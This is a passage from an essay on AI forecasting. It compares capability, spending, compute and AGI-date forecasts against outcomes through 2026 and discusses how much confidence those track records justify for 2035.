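Progress after the Automated Coder is even less certain. Halstead's forecast limits the time from that milestone to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, to allow for faster chip research that the model leaves out. The limit is a judgement, with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years or no limit. In another post from the AI Futures Project, one author attributes part of the disagreement with Kokotajlo to different intuitions about how fast coding agents are improving, even though they use the same model.

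Benchmark scores can also overstate how much work a model can do in practice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that a model's 80% time horizon is roughly a quarter of its 50% horizon, and that the near-perfect reliability needed for unsupervised work would shorten the horizon much further. If a model has the same chance of failing in every hour of a task, a 40-hour horizon at 50% success becomes about 35 minutes at 99%.

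The gap between AI's time horizons at 50% and 90% reliability is wider on tasks with easily checked answers. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, AI would have a 50% horizon of years or even decades and a 90% horizon of hours or days. Forecasters who accept both predictions could still disagree by ten years about when AI will replace a software team.

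Even reliable AI takes time to spread. Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them in less than ten years, and a 25% chance that this will take less than three. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread through most jobs. Portfolio reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%. Forecasters who date AGI by what a system can do will therefore give earlier years than those who date it by its effects on employment.

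### What the forecasts assume about governments

Some of these dates do not account for government action. The AI Futures Project says its forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government action to slow it. It adopted this rule only in August, after finding that its authors had been making different assumptions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 AI Impacts survey, similarly gives dates that assume science continues undisrupted.

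A blockade of Taiwan or a long pause wouldn't show that such conditional forecasts were wrong, because they exclude those cases. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question has no such condition, so careful respondents should allow for wars and bans, which may explain a little of why its date is later. A later wave, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. If the same people answered both kinds of question, analysts could separate doubts about technology from expectations about politics.

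### Spending and compute: the record so far

Analysts have badly underestimated AI spending. A Barron's analysis republished by Mint (2026) compares the first and latest estimates of five companies' capital expenditure in the 2027 financial year.

| Company | Increase in the 2027 estimate |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | 266% (from $82 billion to $301 billion) |
| Oracle | 262% |
| Meta | 162% |
| Amazon | 147% |
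| Microsoft | 78% |
| Average | 183% |

Estimates for 2027 have nearly tripled, compared with an average revision of 33% over the past decade. Their accuracy can't be judged yet, because companies could still cut their plans. The evidence for 2026 is firmer, since the year is almost over and one analyst has called the first estimates for it "laughably low".

Annual budgets at profitable companies have exceeded expectations, but some longer plans have proved too ambitious. OpenAI, which depends on investors, made the most ambitious promise and scaled it back within months. That is a reason to be careful about extending the Barron's pattern to 2035.

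Forecasts of training compute are much harder to score. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models would take more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It forecast the size of the largest run from spending, chip price-performance and run length, and assumed that the compute used for other models would be distributed below that maximum much as in the past. It then drew random samples to count how many models passed the threshold.

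| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

The median projection also put about ten models over the threshold by 2026. Public evidence can't confirm that figure. Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model Epoch AI estimated to be above 10²⁶, and Grok 4 is well above it. GPT-5 is probably below it, at about 7 × 10²⁵ by a speculative estimate. Developers haven't published enough about most later closed models to tell whether they exceed the threshold.

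Two of Epoch AI's counting rules make a low count harder to interpret. The projection covers only models whose training compute outsiders can estimate, so secrecy lowers the count. It also counts reasoning models built on the same original training run as a single model. A count of four or five could therefore occur during a boom in compute if developers disclosed little or shifted from larger models to more reinforcement learning.

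The spending half of the projection is easier to judge. On the cost path in *Slowdown After 2028*, a system about the size of Colossus 2 costs a little over $20 billion. A developer that used a whole site of that size for one training run would therefore come close to the conservative scenario's $30 billion cluster for 2030 four years early.

### Capabilities and dates: the record so far

Panels of general forecasters have mostly been too cautious about benchmarks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament in which, according to Rose Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in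 July 2025. The experts were hardly closer than the superforecasters, though one surprise doesn't prove that a 2.3% forecast was unreasonable.

The institute's 2026 panel did only slightly better on time horizons. When the survey opened in April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which matched the old trend of doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

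The same experts expected AI to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, while the superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours at the end of 2030 would mean doubling every 39 months. That is slower than the 26 months implied by even the sharper compute slowdown in Nesov's figures. Experts either expected a severe slowdown almost at once or didn't check their two answers against each other. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is a quarter of its reported 50% horizon of a working week, it is already about ten hours. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but the 2030 date looks several years too late.

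A self-selected group did better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its survey for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Their median date for AI better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. People who follow AI closely enough to enter such a survey may know more than a general panel, or they may be optimists in a period when optimistic forecasts have been more accurate. One year of results is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

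The milestone forecasts in the 2023 AI Impacts survey also look cautious. Researchers gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. The 2026 agents that complete a week of software work can very probably do that already.

The AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* again in August and found that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, up from about 65% in its earlier assessment. The scenario's largest numerical error was on public concern about AI, which grew less than predicted in the survey the project had chosen to measure it. The project also acknowledges that the Chinese state drive for AGI predicted for mid-2026 hasn't happened.

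The project's revenue method has a more recent test. In August, the method assumed that the leading developer's revenue was growing 5–7-fold a year. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, equivalent to 4.7-fold a year, slightly below that range.

Forecast dates for general AI have mostly moved earlier over the past decade. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Metaculus's median was 2062 in 2020, about 30 years later than it is now. AI Impacts' date for AI being able to do all tasks went from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in a later one. ChatGPT's release between the 2022 and 2023 surveys probably explains the 12-year change between them. New wording can't explain it, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says that the questions barely changed from earlier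 rounds.

People who take full account of the evidence should revise their dates later about as often as earlier. Three revisions in the same direction suggest that AI researchers have been slow to react, though each survey round had different respondents. The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions. *AI 2027* had AI take over programming in early 2027, but by the start of 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was late 2029. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it up to mid-2028, and the August update moved it slightly earlier again.

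### How much two good years say about 2035

Two years of accurate forecasts are evidence mainly against views that predicted something different for those years. Suppose an investor initially gives equal weight to three views: AI progress continues at its recent pace, it continues until 2028 and then slows, or it has already stopped. What happened in 2025 and 2026 had an 80% chance under each of the first two views and a 10% chance under the third. By Bayes' rule, the third view falls from 33% to 6%, and the other two rise to 47% each. The investor still has no new reason to choose between the first two views, which imply very different amounts of compute by 2035.

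Small errors in a growth rate also matter far more over longer periods. If one forecaster thinks time horizons double every five months and another thinks seven, their forecasts differ by a factor of 2.6 after two years and about 70 after nine. Current tests are so noisy that they could easily miss the two-year difference. Successes in forecasting spending, revenue and benchmarks aren't independent, because the same investment boom pushed up all three.

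Some forecasts for 2035 still deserve more trust than others. Panels that gave low odds to results AI achieved soon afterwards deserve less trust about the next few years, and somewhat less about later dates. But a forecaster who was right about benchmarks in 2025 hasn't yet shown that they can predict when investors will stop funding AI, whether automated research will run short of experiments, or how governments will react.

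The Automated Coder milestone will be a more demanding test because it depends on whether a company would give up its human programmers rather than its AI. If no leading developer would make that choice by January 2030, Halstead's 60% will look too high, though an event with a 60% chance fails to happen two times in five. If governments have forced a slowdown by then, the forecast won't have been tested.
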